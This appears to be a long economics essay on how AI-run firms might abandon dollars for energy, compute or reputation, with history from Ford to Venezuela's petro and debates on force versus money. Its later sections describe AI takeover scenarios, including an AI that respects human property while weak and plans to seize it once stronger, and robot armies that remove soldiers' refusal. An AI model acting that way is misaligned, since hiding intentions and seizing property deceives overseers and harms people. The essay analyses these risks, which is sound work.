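The idea of energy money is at least a century old. In December 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford proposed replacing gold with an "energy dollar" that stood for a fixed amount of power used for an hour. He hoped to take over a half-finished dam and its factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and wanted the government to finish the dam by printing notes instead of selling bonds, then retire the notes with income from the electricity. He thought this would weaken the bankers who controlled gold, whom he blamed for wars.

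Congress never took up the currency, and Ford withdrew his offer for the site in 1924 after senators had blocked it for years. Opponents saw his notes as ordinary paper money, at a time when German paper money was collapsing. They had a point, because anyone holding a note would have relied on the government to retire it, not on electricity from the Alabama site.

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on radioactivity, gave the idea more intellectual weight. In *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926), he argued that all real wealth depends on energy and eventually rots or wears out, whereas debts grow by compound interest. A £100 debt at 5% doubles in about 14 years, by which time £100 of wheat would have rotted. Soddy didn't propose paying in energy, though, and thought a basket of goods would be a better standard for money. He wanted to stop banks from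 creating money by lending, and to have the government issue just enough to keep average prices steady.

The Technocracy movement, which became famous in the United States in the winter of 1932–33, went furthest. Its leader, Howard Scott, and the geologist M. King Hubbert wanted engineers to run North America's industry. The engineers would add up the energy available for consumer goods and give every adult an equal share as energy certificates. A coat that took 50 kilowatt-hours to make would cost 50 kilowatt-hours. Nobody could save, lend or give away the certificates, which would expire at the end of the accounting period.

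Energy certificates would have priced goods in energy, but they would not have been a medium of exchange, because the shop would cancel a certificate when a customer used it, as it would a ration coupon. The scheme also ignored every kind of scarcity except energy. Two identical flats would cost the same even if one overlooked a park and the other a motorway, so people would queue for the one overlooking the park.

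Technocracy collapsed as a mass movement almost as fast as it had grown. Newspapers reported in early 1933 that Scott lacked the engineering qualifications he had claimed, and his allies split. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal then offered voters jobs and relief without asking them to abolish prices.

In 2018 Venezuela launched the petro, a cryptocurrency that it said was backed by oil, with one barrel in the ground for each coin. Venezuela had plenty of oil, but holders couldn't exchange a petro for a barrel, and the government didn't have a reputation for keeping its promises. Few people used the petro voluntarily, and the government shut it down in 2024.

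### Why electricity makes poor money

Energy has one clear advantage over compute. A kilowatt-hour will still be exactly 3.6 million joules in 2050, but nobody knows how useful an H100-hour will be by then. However, a joule of electricity is worth far more than a joule of heat in lukewarm water, so a contract has to specify the kind of energy. AIs would presumably choose electricity, because data centres run on it.

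Electricity is very expensive to store. Suppose a battery that holds one megawatt-hour costs $150,000 and lasts 15 years. That is $10,000 a year, so storing $40 worth of electricity for two years would cost $20,000. Power companies make money from batteries by charging and discharging them every day, but someone using electricity as savings would have to leave it in the battery.

The price of electricity depends on the hour and the place because so little of it is stored. On a sunny, windy Sunday there may be more power than anyone wants, and some generators will pay to get rid of it rather than shut down. German wholesale prices were below zero for 457 hours in 2024. A trader who accepted payment in electricity during one of those hours would receive something with a negative value. The trader also couldn't send it to a buyer in Texas, where the price might be high.

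Averaging electricity prices over a year removes the negative hourly prices but not the larger swings between years. German wholesale electricity averaged about €30 a megawatt-hour in 2020, €235 in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, and €80 in 2024. Someone who took out a €300,000 mortgage in 2020 as a debt of 10,000 megawatt-hours would have owed €2.35 million in 2022.

Oil would make better money than electricity because it is easier to store and ship, but its value isn't reliable either. In April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and storage tanks were filling up, the main American oil futures contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel.

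### Is Bitcoin a form of energy money?

Musk cites Bitcoin as money based on energy, and adds that "You can't legislate energy." Chan also suggested in a footnote that Bitcoin already makes compute and energy a kind of currency. Bitcoin uses a lot of electricity because computers called miners compete to add the next batch of payments to the ledger by making trillions of guesses at a number that solves a puzzle. The winner gets new bitcoins (3.125 since April 2024) plus fees. The competition makes it very expensive to rewrite the ledger, because a cheat would have to outguess the honest miners.

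Miners use up the electricity when they make their guesses, and nobody promises to give a bitcoin's owner any energy in return for it. So energy doesn't back Bitcoin the way gold backs a gold receipt.

Using more energy doesn't produce more bitcoins either. The software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks so that miners solve one roughly every ten minutes, however many miners there are. Together they produce about 450 new coins a day. If a bitcoin sells for $100,000, those coins are worth $45 million, and miners will compete until they are spending close to that on electricity and machines. If the price halves, many will switch off their machines, and the rest will go on producing about 450 coins a day with less power. The price of bitcoin therefore affects how much energy miners use much more than their energy use affects the price.

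Ethereum is fairly direct evidence that a cryptocurrency doesn't need to use much energy to have value. In September 2022 it replaced mining with a system in which people pledge ether to help run the ledger. Its electricity use fell by more than 99%, and people went on buying and using ether. Bitcoin's supporters argue, however, that mining makes Bitcoin harder to tamper with.

### The best case for energy

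A claim on future delivery of electricity would work better as money than a charged battery. Traders already buy and sell contracts for electricity years ahead on exchanges, typically for a steady supply at a named point on the grid over a month, a quarter or a year. A data centre that had contracted for more power than it needed could pay its suppliers with part of the contract, and a supplier with a data centre on the same grid could use the power or pass the claim on.

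Such claims might circulate in a region where electricity was most firms' largest cost. To spread further, they would need long-distance power lines or cheap fuel made from electricity, so that a surplus in one place could relieve a shortage in another. Much cheaper long-term storage would also help steady the price by letting traders buy power in summer and sell it in winter. Even then, holders would have to trust the power company to deliver.

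Musk's orbiting data centres would remove one of these problems, since solar panels in the right orbit are nearly always in sunlight and produce about the same amount of power every hour. But sending that power from one satellite to another would be hard. It would be far easier to run the buyer's program on the satellite that had the power and send back the results. The seller would then be paying in compute, and the two sides would have to agree on what a chip-hour was worth.

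## What would people gain or lose if AIs stopped using dollars?

If AI-run firms stopped using dollars, the effect on people would depend mostly on what they own. Take a household with $50,000 in the bank, $50,000 of shares in a power company, a house with no mortgage and a wage of $60,000 a year.

Dollars would keep some value because firms would still need them to pay American taxes, but fewer sellers would want them. Suppose a dollar buys half as much from AI-run firms as before the switch.

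| What the household has | If AI-run firms trade in compute | If they trade in energy | If they trade on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | Half as much as before, after swapping dollars for chip-hours | Half as much, after swapping dollars for electricity claims | Only what firms that need dollars for tax will supply |
| Power company shares | As much as before, if data centres pay the company in chip-hours | As much as before, since the company produces what backs the money | Whatever the company is willing to order for its shareholders |
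| House | Chip-hours, if a firm wants the land | Electricity claims, if a firm wants the land | Favours, if a firm wants the land |
| Wage | Half as much, or nothing if an AI takes the job | The same | Very little |

If the power company charges in whatever data centres use as money and pays a 4% dividend, the dividend buys $2,000 worth of AI-made goods a year before and after the switch. But state regulators set many American electricity prices in dollars, and shares in a company that had to sell at those prices would behave more like the bank deposit.

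Reputation would be the hardest system for the household to use. In Kocherlakota's terms, the household's bank balance is a record of what it has done for other people. AIs that kept their own records could ignore that balance, and the household would have to build a new record with little to offer them.

A household with debts might do better. If it had a $200,000 mortgage and $50,000 in shares, selling the shares before the switch would pay off a quarter of the mortgage. After the switch, the same shares might be worth $100,000, enough to pay off half.

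### What happened in Ecuador and Cuba

Something similar has happened in several countries where people gave up the local currency for the US dollar, which economists call dollarisation. In Ecuador, a dollar cost about 7,000 sucres at the start of 1999. A year later the government adopted the dollar and exchanged sucres at 25,000 to the dollar. A family with sucre savings worth $50,000 at the start of 1999 ended up with $14,000, but families who owned farms still had their land.

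But the sucre was already collapsing, and Ecuador dollarised to stop the collapse. Inflation fell from over 90% in 2000 to less than 5% within a few years. AIs might abandon a dollar that was sound, so we can learn little from most of the Ecuadorian savers' losses about what a switch by AIs would do.

Cuba is a closer parallel because it had two currencies at once. In 1993 the government let Cubans hold dollars, and soon many imported goods were sold only in shops that took dollars. State employees still earned pesos. In the early 2000s a doctor might earn 500 pesos a month, worth about $20, so a waiter who got a dollar a day in tips from tourists could buy more in those shops than the doctor. People still paid for rationed food and most state services in pesos.

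The doctor was paid in a currency that the best-stocked shops didn't accept. Ecuador's employers, by contrast, switched to paying in dollars, so workers there could earn the new money. People could also earn chip-hours from AIs, but only if they had something AIs would buy.

### Would ownership matter more than the currency?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe who would earn the income if AI could do every job. In their model, production needs hardware (including chips, robots and ordinary machines) and instructions for the hardware to follow. People and AI can both supply instructions. Once AI can supply all of them, it can be copied onto any available chip, so instructions become plentiful and hardware limits production. The hardware owners' share of income then rises towards 100%.

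This model doesn't include money, so its result is the same in dollars, chip-hours or kilowatt-hours. Suppose AI-run firms buy $1 trillion worth of electricity a year. If people own all the power stations, they can claim $1 trillion worth of AI-made goods a year, less running costs, whatever the currency. If they own a tenth of the stations, they can claim a tenth as much.

If people own the power stations and chip factories, a currency based on energy or compute would tie AIs to people more firmly than the dollar does, because AIs might find a way to do without dollars but can't do without electricity. The owners would also issue the money, so they would receive the seigniorage, which is the profit from issuing it.

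If AI-run firms own the power stations, the same switch would hurt people. Their bank deposits would be among the few claims they still had on what AIs produce, and the switch would make those deposits worth less. To get any of the new money, people would have to sell AIs something else, such as land.

People own the chips today, though mostly through a few companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Shares in such companies are very unevenly spread. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

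The best argument that the currency matters is that a switch from dollars to compute would move purchasing power from almost everybody to people who are mostly rich already. Nearly every American family has a bank account, while the richest tenth own close to nine tenths of the shares. If AI-run firms issued the first units of a new currency to one another, they would start with all of it.

Savers could lose a lot. If dollars lost half their purchasing power, holders of the $19 trillion narrow money supply would lose the equivalent of $9.5 trillion. People and companies that owe dollars would gain much of that, because banks create most deposits by making loans. A data-centre company that had borrowed heavily in dollars could abandon the currency and then repay its lenders in dollars worth less than the ones it borrowed.

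But savers can lose this money only once, whereas the owners of chips and power stations collect income every year. Many families also have little to lose. The typical American family had about $8,000 in bank accounts in 2022, which would not support it for long even if the dollar kept its value. Over a few decades, ownership of chips and power stations therefore seems much more important than the loss of savings, although that loss would still be serious for someone who had just retired on them.

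Growiec and colleagues also consider AIs that own hardware themselves. They point out that for people in a given country, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AIs. They also find that as the AIs' share grows, inequality among people may fall, because there is less capital income for people to share unequally. A government that tracked only inequality could mistake this for an improvement.

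### What would a share of the world's compute be worth?

Giving everybody some compute would be one way to share out the AIs' money. In 2024 Sam Altman, who had paid for a trial of cash payments to about 3,000 people, wondered whether "universal basic compute" might be better than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He gave no further details, according to TechSpot.

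An equal share of the world's AI computing would not be worth much yet. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s were running at the end of 2025. That is about 140 billion chip-hours a year, or 17.5 hours for each of eight billion people. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. At those two prices, each person's share would be worth $48 to $62 a year. The broader estimate of annual computing that the CFTC cites works out to $54 to $163 per person.

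That would be a real help to someone who lives on $2 a day, but it wouldn't replace an American wage. It would also require the companies using those chips today to give up all of them.

According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, in July 2025 Altman imagined giving everyone on Earth far more, a trillion tokens each, which they could trade, pool or sell. At $1 per million tokens, each person's share would be worth $1 million, and all the shares together would be worth about 70 times the world's annual output. He must have been thinking of a future with vastly more computing power, but tokens would then be far cheaper, so nobody would get $1 million. A fixed percentage of the world's compute would be safer than a fixed number of tokens, because it would grow as people built more chips.

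Most people would probably sell their chip-hours because they would have no use for them. Selling one year's hours is harmless if they get more the next year, but being able to sell the right to all future hours would be a problem. Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to transfer or accumulate such stakes, because the policy would then stop reducing inequality.

From 1992, Russia gave each citizen a transferable voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers to company managers and investors for a few dollars. Alaska's residents, by contrast, can't sell their stake in the state's oil fund, which has paid them a dividend every year since 1982.

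Somebody also has to guarantee the payments. People promised a slice of GPT-7's compute would rely on OpenAI to keep that promise, and a farmer in Malawi could do little if OpenAI broke it. Weeks argues that private schemes like this risk making citizens dependent on companies. Governments break promises too. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's highest court ruled that he could.

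Altman has since broadened the idea. In April 2026 he said he believed in basic income less than he used to, and proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's policy proposals that month included a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay citizens the returns. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that the proposal leaves open where the fund's money would come from, though Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so citizens have no guarantee of a payout yet.

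American politicians have begun to make offers too. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. Paying that to every American would cost about $340 billion a year, nearly as much as renting every AI chip that was running at the end of 2025. By October, politicians on both sides were showing interest in "universal basic capital", according to MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026).

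Shares in a fund look better to me than chip-hours. The shares would pay out whether the profits went to chip owners, power companies or somebody else, and courts have centuries of practice in protecting shareholders. Unlike a fixed payment of $1,000, they would also hold their value if AIs changed currencies, as long as the companies could charge in the new one.

### What would governments lose?

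The most obvious loss would be seigniorage, the government's gain from issuing money on which it pays no interest, but this loss would be small. People hold about $2.3 trillion of American notes and coins. If the government had to borrow that money at 4% instead, it would pay $92 billion a year. But AIs don't hold cash. If fast-trading AIs held only $10 billion in dollars, the government would lose at most $400 million a year when they stopped using them. The loss would become serious only if people gave up dollars too.

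Interest-rate policy would weaken more. To slow the economy, the Federal Reserve makes dollar loans more expensive. When mortgage rates rise from 3% to 7%, the monthly payment on a new 30-year, $300,000 loan rises from about $1,265 to $1,996. If AI-run firms lent to one another in chip-hours, higher dollar rates would barely affect them. If those firms were building so many data centres that electricity prices rose, the Federal Reserve could still raise rates, but home buyers would cut back while the firms kept building.

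Ecuador has had this problem since it adopted the dollar in 2000. When oil prices fell in 2014, neighbouring Colombia let its peso drop, which made Colombian exports cheaper. Ecuador couldn't devalue the dollar, so it put surcharges of up to 45% on imports. It also can't print dollars to rescue a failing bank, just as the Federal Reserve couldn't print chip-hours to rescue one.

But a separate currency could also protect people's savings. If AI-run firms borrowed from one another in chip-hours and then defaulted, the losses might never reach people's banks.

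American sanctions would also be weaker. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The United States could punish the bank because the payments went through New York. It would not have this power over two AI-run firms abroad that paid each other in claims on electricity, although it could still ban exports to them.

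Governments also use payment records to collect taxes and catch criminals. The US tax agency estimates that Americans fail to report only about 1% of their wages, which employers report separately, but about 55% of the income that nobody else reports. If AI-run firms stopped using banks, much more of the economy could resemble that second group. AMRO argued for Asian tokens in Project Syndicate partly because they would keep transactions visible to regulators.

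What AIs used instead of dollars would determine how much of their trade governments could still see. A public blockchain shows every payment but usually not who made it. A reputation system has to let traders look up one another's histories, so tax inspectors might be able to read them too. The inspectors would then have to put a dollar value on each favour.

Governments could respond by selling something that AIs need. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal for states to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to make them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Firms would pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to dodge than a tax on profits. If a government accepted only dollars for the permits, AI-run firms would also have a new reason to earn dollars.

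### Competing with AIs for energy and land

Feeding a person through the American food system takes nearly as much energy as running an H100 chip, so an AI economy could spare that energy less easily than the body's own needs suggest. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, but the food system uses roughly ten times as much energy as the food contains, including fertiliser, transport, refrigeration and cooking. That comes to about 24 kilowatt-hours a day per person, compared with about 30 for an H100 and its share of the server and cooling.

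At $2.74 an hour, the chip earns about $66 a day. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip's electricity costs $2.40 a day. If the price of electricity rose fivefold, the chip's owner would pay $12 a day and keep it running, but a family with electric heating would have to turn the heating down.

Land could become a bigger problem. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land might produce an average of 20 kilowatts, enough to run about 15 H100s. Solar developers already outbid farmers. American cropland rents for an average of about $160 an acre a year, while solar developers often offer about $1,000.

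AI is far from displacing the world's farms. Solar panels to power all 16 million H100-equivalents would cover about 2,100 square kilometres, which is smaller than Luxembourg and about one part in 7,600 of the world's cropland. AI's land use would have to double 13 times to equal all of that cropland, and companies would presumably use deserts and rooftops first. But if AI's land use doubled every year, it would reach that size in only 13 years.

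AIs could outbid people for land and energy even if they kept using dollars. An energy currency might make this somewhat worse. Gold costs far more than it would if people wanted it only for jewellery and electronics, because many people also buy it as savings. If AIs saved in claims on future electricity, those claims could become more expensive in the same way, and so could a household's fixed-price electricity contract. But higher prices would encourage companies to build more power stations, so the effect might not last.

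People with fixed incomes would suffer most. A pensioner who gets $2,000 a month and spends $1,450 on rent, food and electricity could not afford all three if their prices doubled.

Adjusting pensions for inflation might not help poor pensioners. Suppose rent, food and energy make up 55% of the average household's spending but 80% of a poor pensioner's. If the prices of these essentials rise by 50% while robots make everything else 60% cheaper, the average cost of living hardly changes, so the pension hardly rises, even though the pensioner's costs go up by 28%.

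The household with the house and the power company shares would be fairly safe, because it would pay no rent and its dividends would probably rise with its electricity bill. A tenant with the same wage and $100,000 in the bank would have neither protection.

A tax on land could help the tenant. Growiec and colleagues note that landowners can't move land abroad to avoid tax, and that taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, so the usual objection is that the tax wouldn't raise enough. But that share would grow if AIs bid up the price of land, and a government that divided the revenue equally could pay people more as their rents went up.

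## Can military power override money?

Owning a power station protects people from a change of currency only as long as nobody takes the power station. A homeowner calls the police to remove squatters, and a bank customer goes to court if the bank refuses to return a deposit. Both rely on someone who could use force on their behalf.

This suggests an argument that military power matters much more than the choice of currency. Money is a claim on things that other people have, and it is worth little unless they honour it or somebody makes them. A group that can take what it wants without being stopped doesn't need to pay. So dollars, chip-hours and shares would all be worth only what the side with the strongest army allowed. The commenter who preferred shares in a nuclear power company to money in the bank had this worry about military robots.

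Property does ultimately depend on force. But armies cost money, soldiers may disobey, and robbing a supplier once does not secure supplies every year.

### Do soldiers get gold, or does gold get soldiers?

In January 43 BC, the Roman Senate considered whether to give Mark Antony, who was fighting a civil war, control of a province in Gaul. Cicero objected in *Philippic 5* that the province would supply Antony with cavalry and, above all, with "the sinews of war, infinite treasure".

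Niccolò Machiavelli disagreed with that maxim about 1,550 years later in his *Discourses on Livy*, though he credited it to the historian Quintus Curtius. In the Standard Ebooks edition, the chapter is called *That contrary to the vulgar opinion, money is not the sinews of war*. Machiavelli accepted that a ruler needs money but thought an army mattered more, because gold alone can't get good soldiers, while "good soldiers may readily get you gold".

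Machiavelli told a story about a king of Macedonia who showed his treasure to envoys from a tribe of Gauls, hoping to frighten them. The Gauls had been ready to make peace, but after seeing the gold they broke off the talks and ruined him. On this view, wealth its owner can't defend is worse than useless, because it gives others a reason to attack. The same would apply to data centres and power stations that people owned but couldn't defend.

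Machiavelli's other examples are mixed. Alexander the Great's case supports him, since ancient writers say that Alexander invaded Persia in debt and then captured its treasuries. But Sparta, which Machiavelli praised for beating wealthy Athens, won only after Persia had paid for a Spartan fleet. And Rome ran so short of money during the war with Hannibal that contractors had to supply its army in Spain on credit, although Machiavelli wrote that the Romans never ran short of gold because they fought with iron.

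The events after Cicero's speech support both men. By the end of 43 BC, Antony had allied with his rival Octavian, and they had Cicero and many rich Romans killed, partly to sell the victims' estates. Their soldiers got them gold, but they needed it because they had promised the soldiers large bonuses.

Soldiers who didn't like an offer could leave. In the same speech, Cicero praised two legions for deserting Antony and said they had shouted down his promises. He attributed this to their courage. The historian Appian adds that Antony had offered the men 100 drachmas each, when Octavian was already paying 500.

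Armies and money have usually depended on each other, and modern writers mostly agree. Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might* points out that military power requires a thriving economy, and that which matters more depends on the context. According to *Rethinking Power*, a US Army War College article, the British historian E. H. Carr gave military power "supreme importance" but also treated economic power and power over opinion as major kinds of power.

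### Is force a kind of money?

An army that could get its owner anything, as money nearly can, would make money unnecessary. In 1963, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons compared force to the gold that once backed banknotes. People used to accept banknotes without asking for the gold, and he thought they accept officials' authority in much the same way. The government keeps force in reserve for the few who don't.

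Parsons extended the comparison to banking. Voters deposit their support with political leaders, who commit it to policies the voters never specifically approved, just as a bank lends out deposits. Neither the leaders nor the bank could meet all their obligations at once. Suppose a country has 100 million taxpayers and enough inspectors to pursue one million of them. If half a million refuse to pay, the inspectors can pursue them all. If 50 million refuse, 98% of them will get away with it, and the government faces something like a bank run.

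Other sociologists thought this made power sound too agreeable. Giddens (1968) complained in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* that Parsons had set aside most of what earlier theories said about coercion. Chazel (1964) argued in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* that power rests on mastery of force and exists before the law recognises it. If Chazel is right, a conqueror can take a mine first and get the legal title later.

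The political scientist David Baldwin objected in *Money and Power* (1971) that power is much harder to exchange than money. He found nothing in politics that works as a general medium of exchange or as a unit of account. A police badge lets an officer stop a car but do little else. Baldwin suspected this was a good thing, because in a totalitarian state membership of the ruling party can work almost like money, giving its holder power over people at home, in shops and on the street.

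Baldwin also rejected the comparison between force and gold. Parsons had treated gold as the ultimate basis of money's value, which most economists regarded as a mistake. By then gold wasn't part of the American money supply.

Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) gives examples of power that works for one purpose but not for another. He compared strong countries that fail for this reason to a player who has a great bridge hand but is playing poker. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for the leadership of the Third World. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. When North Korea captured the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, planes loaded with nuclear weapons were no help in rescuing it.

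More recent wars also fit this view. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, argues that the United States has been unable to turn its huge military advantage into political success since the Cold War, especially when trying to build new governments after wars such as those in Afghanistan and Iraq. McCallion works for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer such wars, but few people would now call either occupation a success.

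Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defended the wider usefulness of military power, arguing that force often works indirectly. American protection made it easier for allies in Europe and Asia to trade with one another, and a country that protects others can ask for something in return. In 1967, for example, while the United States was deciding how many troops to keep in West Germany, the German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold, so the troops were in effect supporting the dollar. Baldwin was unconvinced, and the two were still arguing in 1999, when Art replied in *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

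Baldwin seems right that force isn't a general currency, but AIs wouldn't need one to stop paying people. They would only have to take the things they would otherwise buy, such as land, chips and power stations, which are much easier to seize than loyalty or political leadership. Occupying armies usually struggle because they need local people to work for them, but AIs wouldn't have that problem if they could do all the work themselves.

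### Kings and their creditors

Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar, a religious and military order that also ran a bank and looked after much of his treasury. In October 1307 his officers arrested Templars all over France and tortured many into confessing to heresy. Most Templars in France were not fighting men, so they could do little to defend themselves. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and gave most of its property to another order, the Hospitallers, but Philip made the Hospitallers pay him a large sum.

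Edward III of England borrowed heavily from two Florentine banks, the Bardi and the Peruzzi, to fight France, and in the 1340s he stopped repaying them. He didn't have to seize anything, and Florence had no way to send an army to collect. Both banks had failed by 1346. The chronicler Giovanni Villani put the king's debts at about 1.5 million gold florins, though modern historians think they were smaller and that the banks had other troubles too. Edward found other money, mostly from English merchants and taxes on wool, and won the Battle of Crécy in the year the Bardi failed.

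These cases suggest that a ruler can cheat lenders and prosper, at least for a while. But a country that lenders trust can afford a bigger war. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payment on more than £1 million he owed London bankers, which made others reluctant to lend. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and guaranteed the government's debts. The debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million within a decade. The government paid as much as 14% interest in the early 1690s, but only about 3% by the 1730s.

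Cheap credit let a government spend far more on war. A government that can spare £6 million a year for interest can borrow £100 million at 6%, or £200 million at 3%. By the 1780s Britain and France had debts of similar size, but France, which had defaulted several times, paid nearly twice as much interest. Although France had far more people and a bigger economy, Britain could pay for a larger navy and for its allies' armies. Napoleon, who relied much more on taxes and plunder, lost. OUPblog describes a wartime credit advantage for democracies in general, and asks why they don't use it more.

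Britain had a reason to repay its lenders because it expected to need them for the next war. AIs that depended on human lenders or suppliers would have a similar reason, but AIs that could produce everything themselves would not.

### What Russia's frozen reserves show

Russia has a large army and thousands of nuclear weapons, but it hasn't been able to get its frozen money back. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. About two thirds of the frozen money was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments.

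At the start of 2026, Russia still legally owned the reserves but couldn't spend them. Western governments had used the profits from investing them to back a $50 billion loan to Ukraine, but hadn't taken the reserves themselves. Until December 2025, every EU country had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could have ended it. The EU then made the freeze indefinite. That same month, its leaders failed to agree on lending the frozen money to Ukraine, partly because Belgium feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. They agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

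In this case, the ledger's location mattered more than the size of Russia's army. To recover the money by force, Russia would have had to coerce Belgium, a NATO member. Russia did retaliate against Western companies within its own borders, taking control of Danone's and Carlsberg's local businesses in 2023.

But the freeze didn't stop the war either. Russia went on selling oil, and it paid its soldiers in roubles, which its own central bank can create. It also kept gold worth about $130 billion inside the country, where nobody could freeze it. Other central banks seem to have learned from this. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade.

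An AI's dollars would be like Russia's reserves at Euroclear, since a bank or a stablecoin issuer could freeze them. Servers, robots and power stations that the AI physically controlled would be more like Russia's gold in Moscow. Freezing the AI's dollars might stop it from buying more equipment, but it could still use what it already had.

### When does it pay to seize?

Suppose one side could pay for something worth 100, or try to take it. If the attempt succeeds with probability p and costs C whether or not it succeeds, the expected gain is:

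p × 100 − C

If an attacker has a 0.9 chance of seizing something worth 100, and trying costs 30, it gains 60 on average after costs. If the victim would refuse to trade afterwards, the attacker should keep paying only if future trade is worth more than 60. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the cost is 60, the attacker loses 10 on average, so it should respect the claim even if it never wants to trade again.

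| Chance of success | Cost of trying | What the attacker gets if it wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 50, because fighting destroys half | 15 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100 | −10 |

As with promises between AI firms, the value of future trade depends on patience. If trade brings in 5 a year for ever, it is worth 100 today to someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, but only 50 at a discount rate of 10%. The impatient trader therefore attacks in a case where the patient one would keep paying.

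The second row of the table matters because much of an automated economy would be fragile. An army can capture a wheat field without doing it much harm, but a data centre is easy to wreck, and its owners could wipe the software before it was captured. However, AI could also give an invader more to steal. Much of a modern economy's wealth is in people's skills, which an invader can't easily take. If AI made those skills worthless, more of the wealth would be in chips, land and machines.

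Even when an attack would be profitable, both sides may prefer a deal. In the first row, the attack uses up 30, leaving the attacker with an expected 60 and the victim with an expected 10, even if the victim's defence costs nothing. Both would do better with a deal that gives the attacker 75 and the victim 25. People might "sell" their power stations to AIs on those terms, and the dollars would change hands and the courts would register the sale as usual. Force could therefore decide who got what even in an economy with no theft.

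Such a deal is safe only while the balance of power stays the same. Suppose an AI faces the odds in the last row today, but expects to face those in the first row in five years. Its best strategy would be to respect property now and plan to take it later. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of what it would do once it was stronger.

### Soldiers who refuse

A ruler who wants to seize something by force needs to persuade, pay or frighten thousands of soldiers into helping, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained President Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Commanders of the elite units assigned to do it held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

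An officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out, because the government may find others who will obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him, and other officers led the soldiers into the city, where they killed hundreds of people or more.

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person's approval, could remove much of this check. They could also make a plot easier to keep secret, because one person with a robot army wouldn't need thousands of accomplices who might leak it. Octavian had to outbid Antony for soldiers, but someone who controlled an army of robots would need only electricity, parts and ammunition, and might be able to seize those too.

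Armies had not reached that point in 2025. Ukraine and Russia used some drones that could follow a target on their own for the last few hundred metres after jamming cut the link to the pilot, but a person had usually chosen the target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. Those machines had remote human operators, who could still have refused.

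Militaries are under strong pressure to remove the operators. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and training enough pilots is slow. A drone that needs no radio link is also much harder to jam. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a UN committee resolution on moving towards rules for autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

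A government could build autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders, and a robot that reliably did so would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. A government would probably notice if a billionaire started building thousands of robot tanks. The greater danger may be the government's own army, because whoever could update the robots' software could change which orders they refused, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Requiring the legislature and the courts to approve each update might help, provided nobody could install one without them.

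### Would AIs respect property?

All of this could happen with AIs that obey people. If they didn't, they might use force for their own purposes. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. They might not want to, and some people think that AIs would respect human property even if they cared nothing for humans.

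Their main argument is that theft usually leaves the thief worse off than trade would. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and its neighbours haven't conquered it. Most people who could rob someone weaker don't, partly out of kindness but also because they would risk injury and punishment and lose a trading partner.

AIs would also have property of their own to protect. If they took everything from people because people were weak and unproductive, an AI that later fell behind newer models could expect the same treatment. An AI that understood this might defend human property for selfish reasons. Younger adults could vote to confiscate pensioners' savings, but they have a similar reason not to, since they expect to be old one day.

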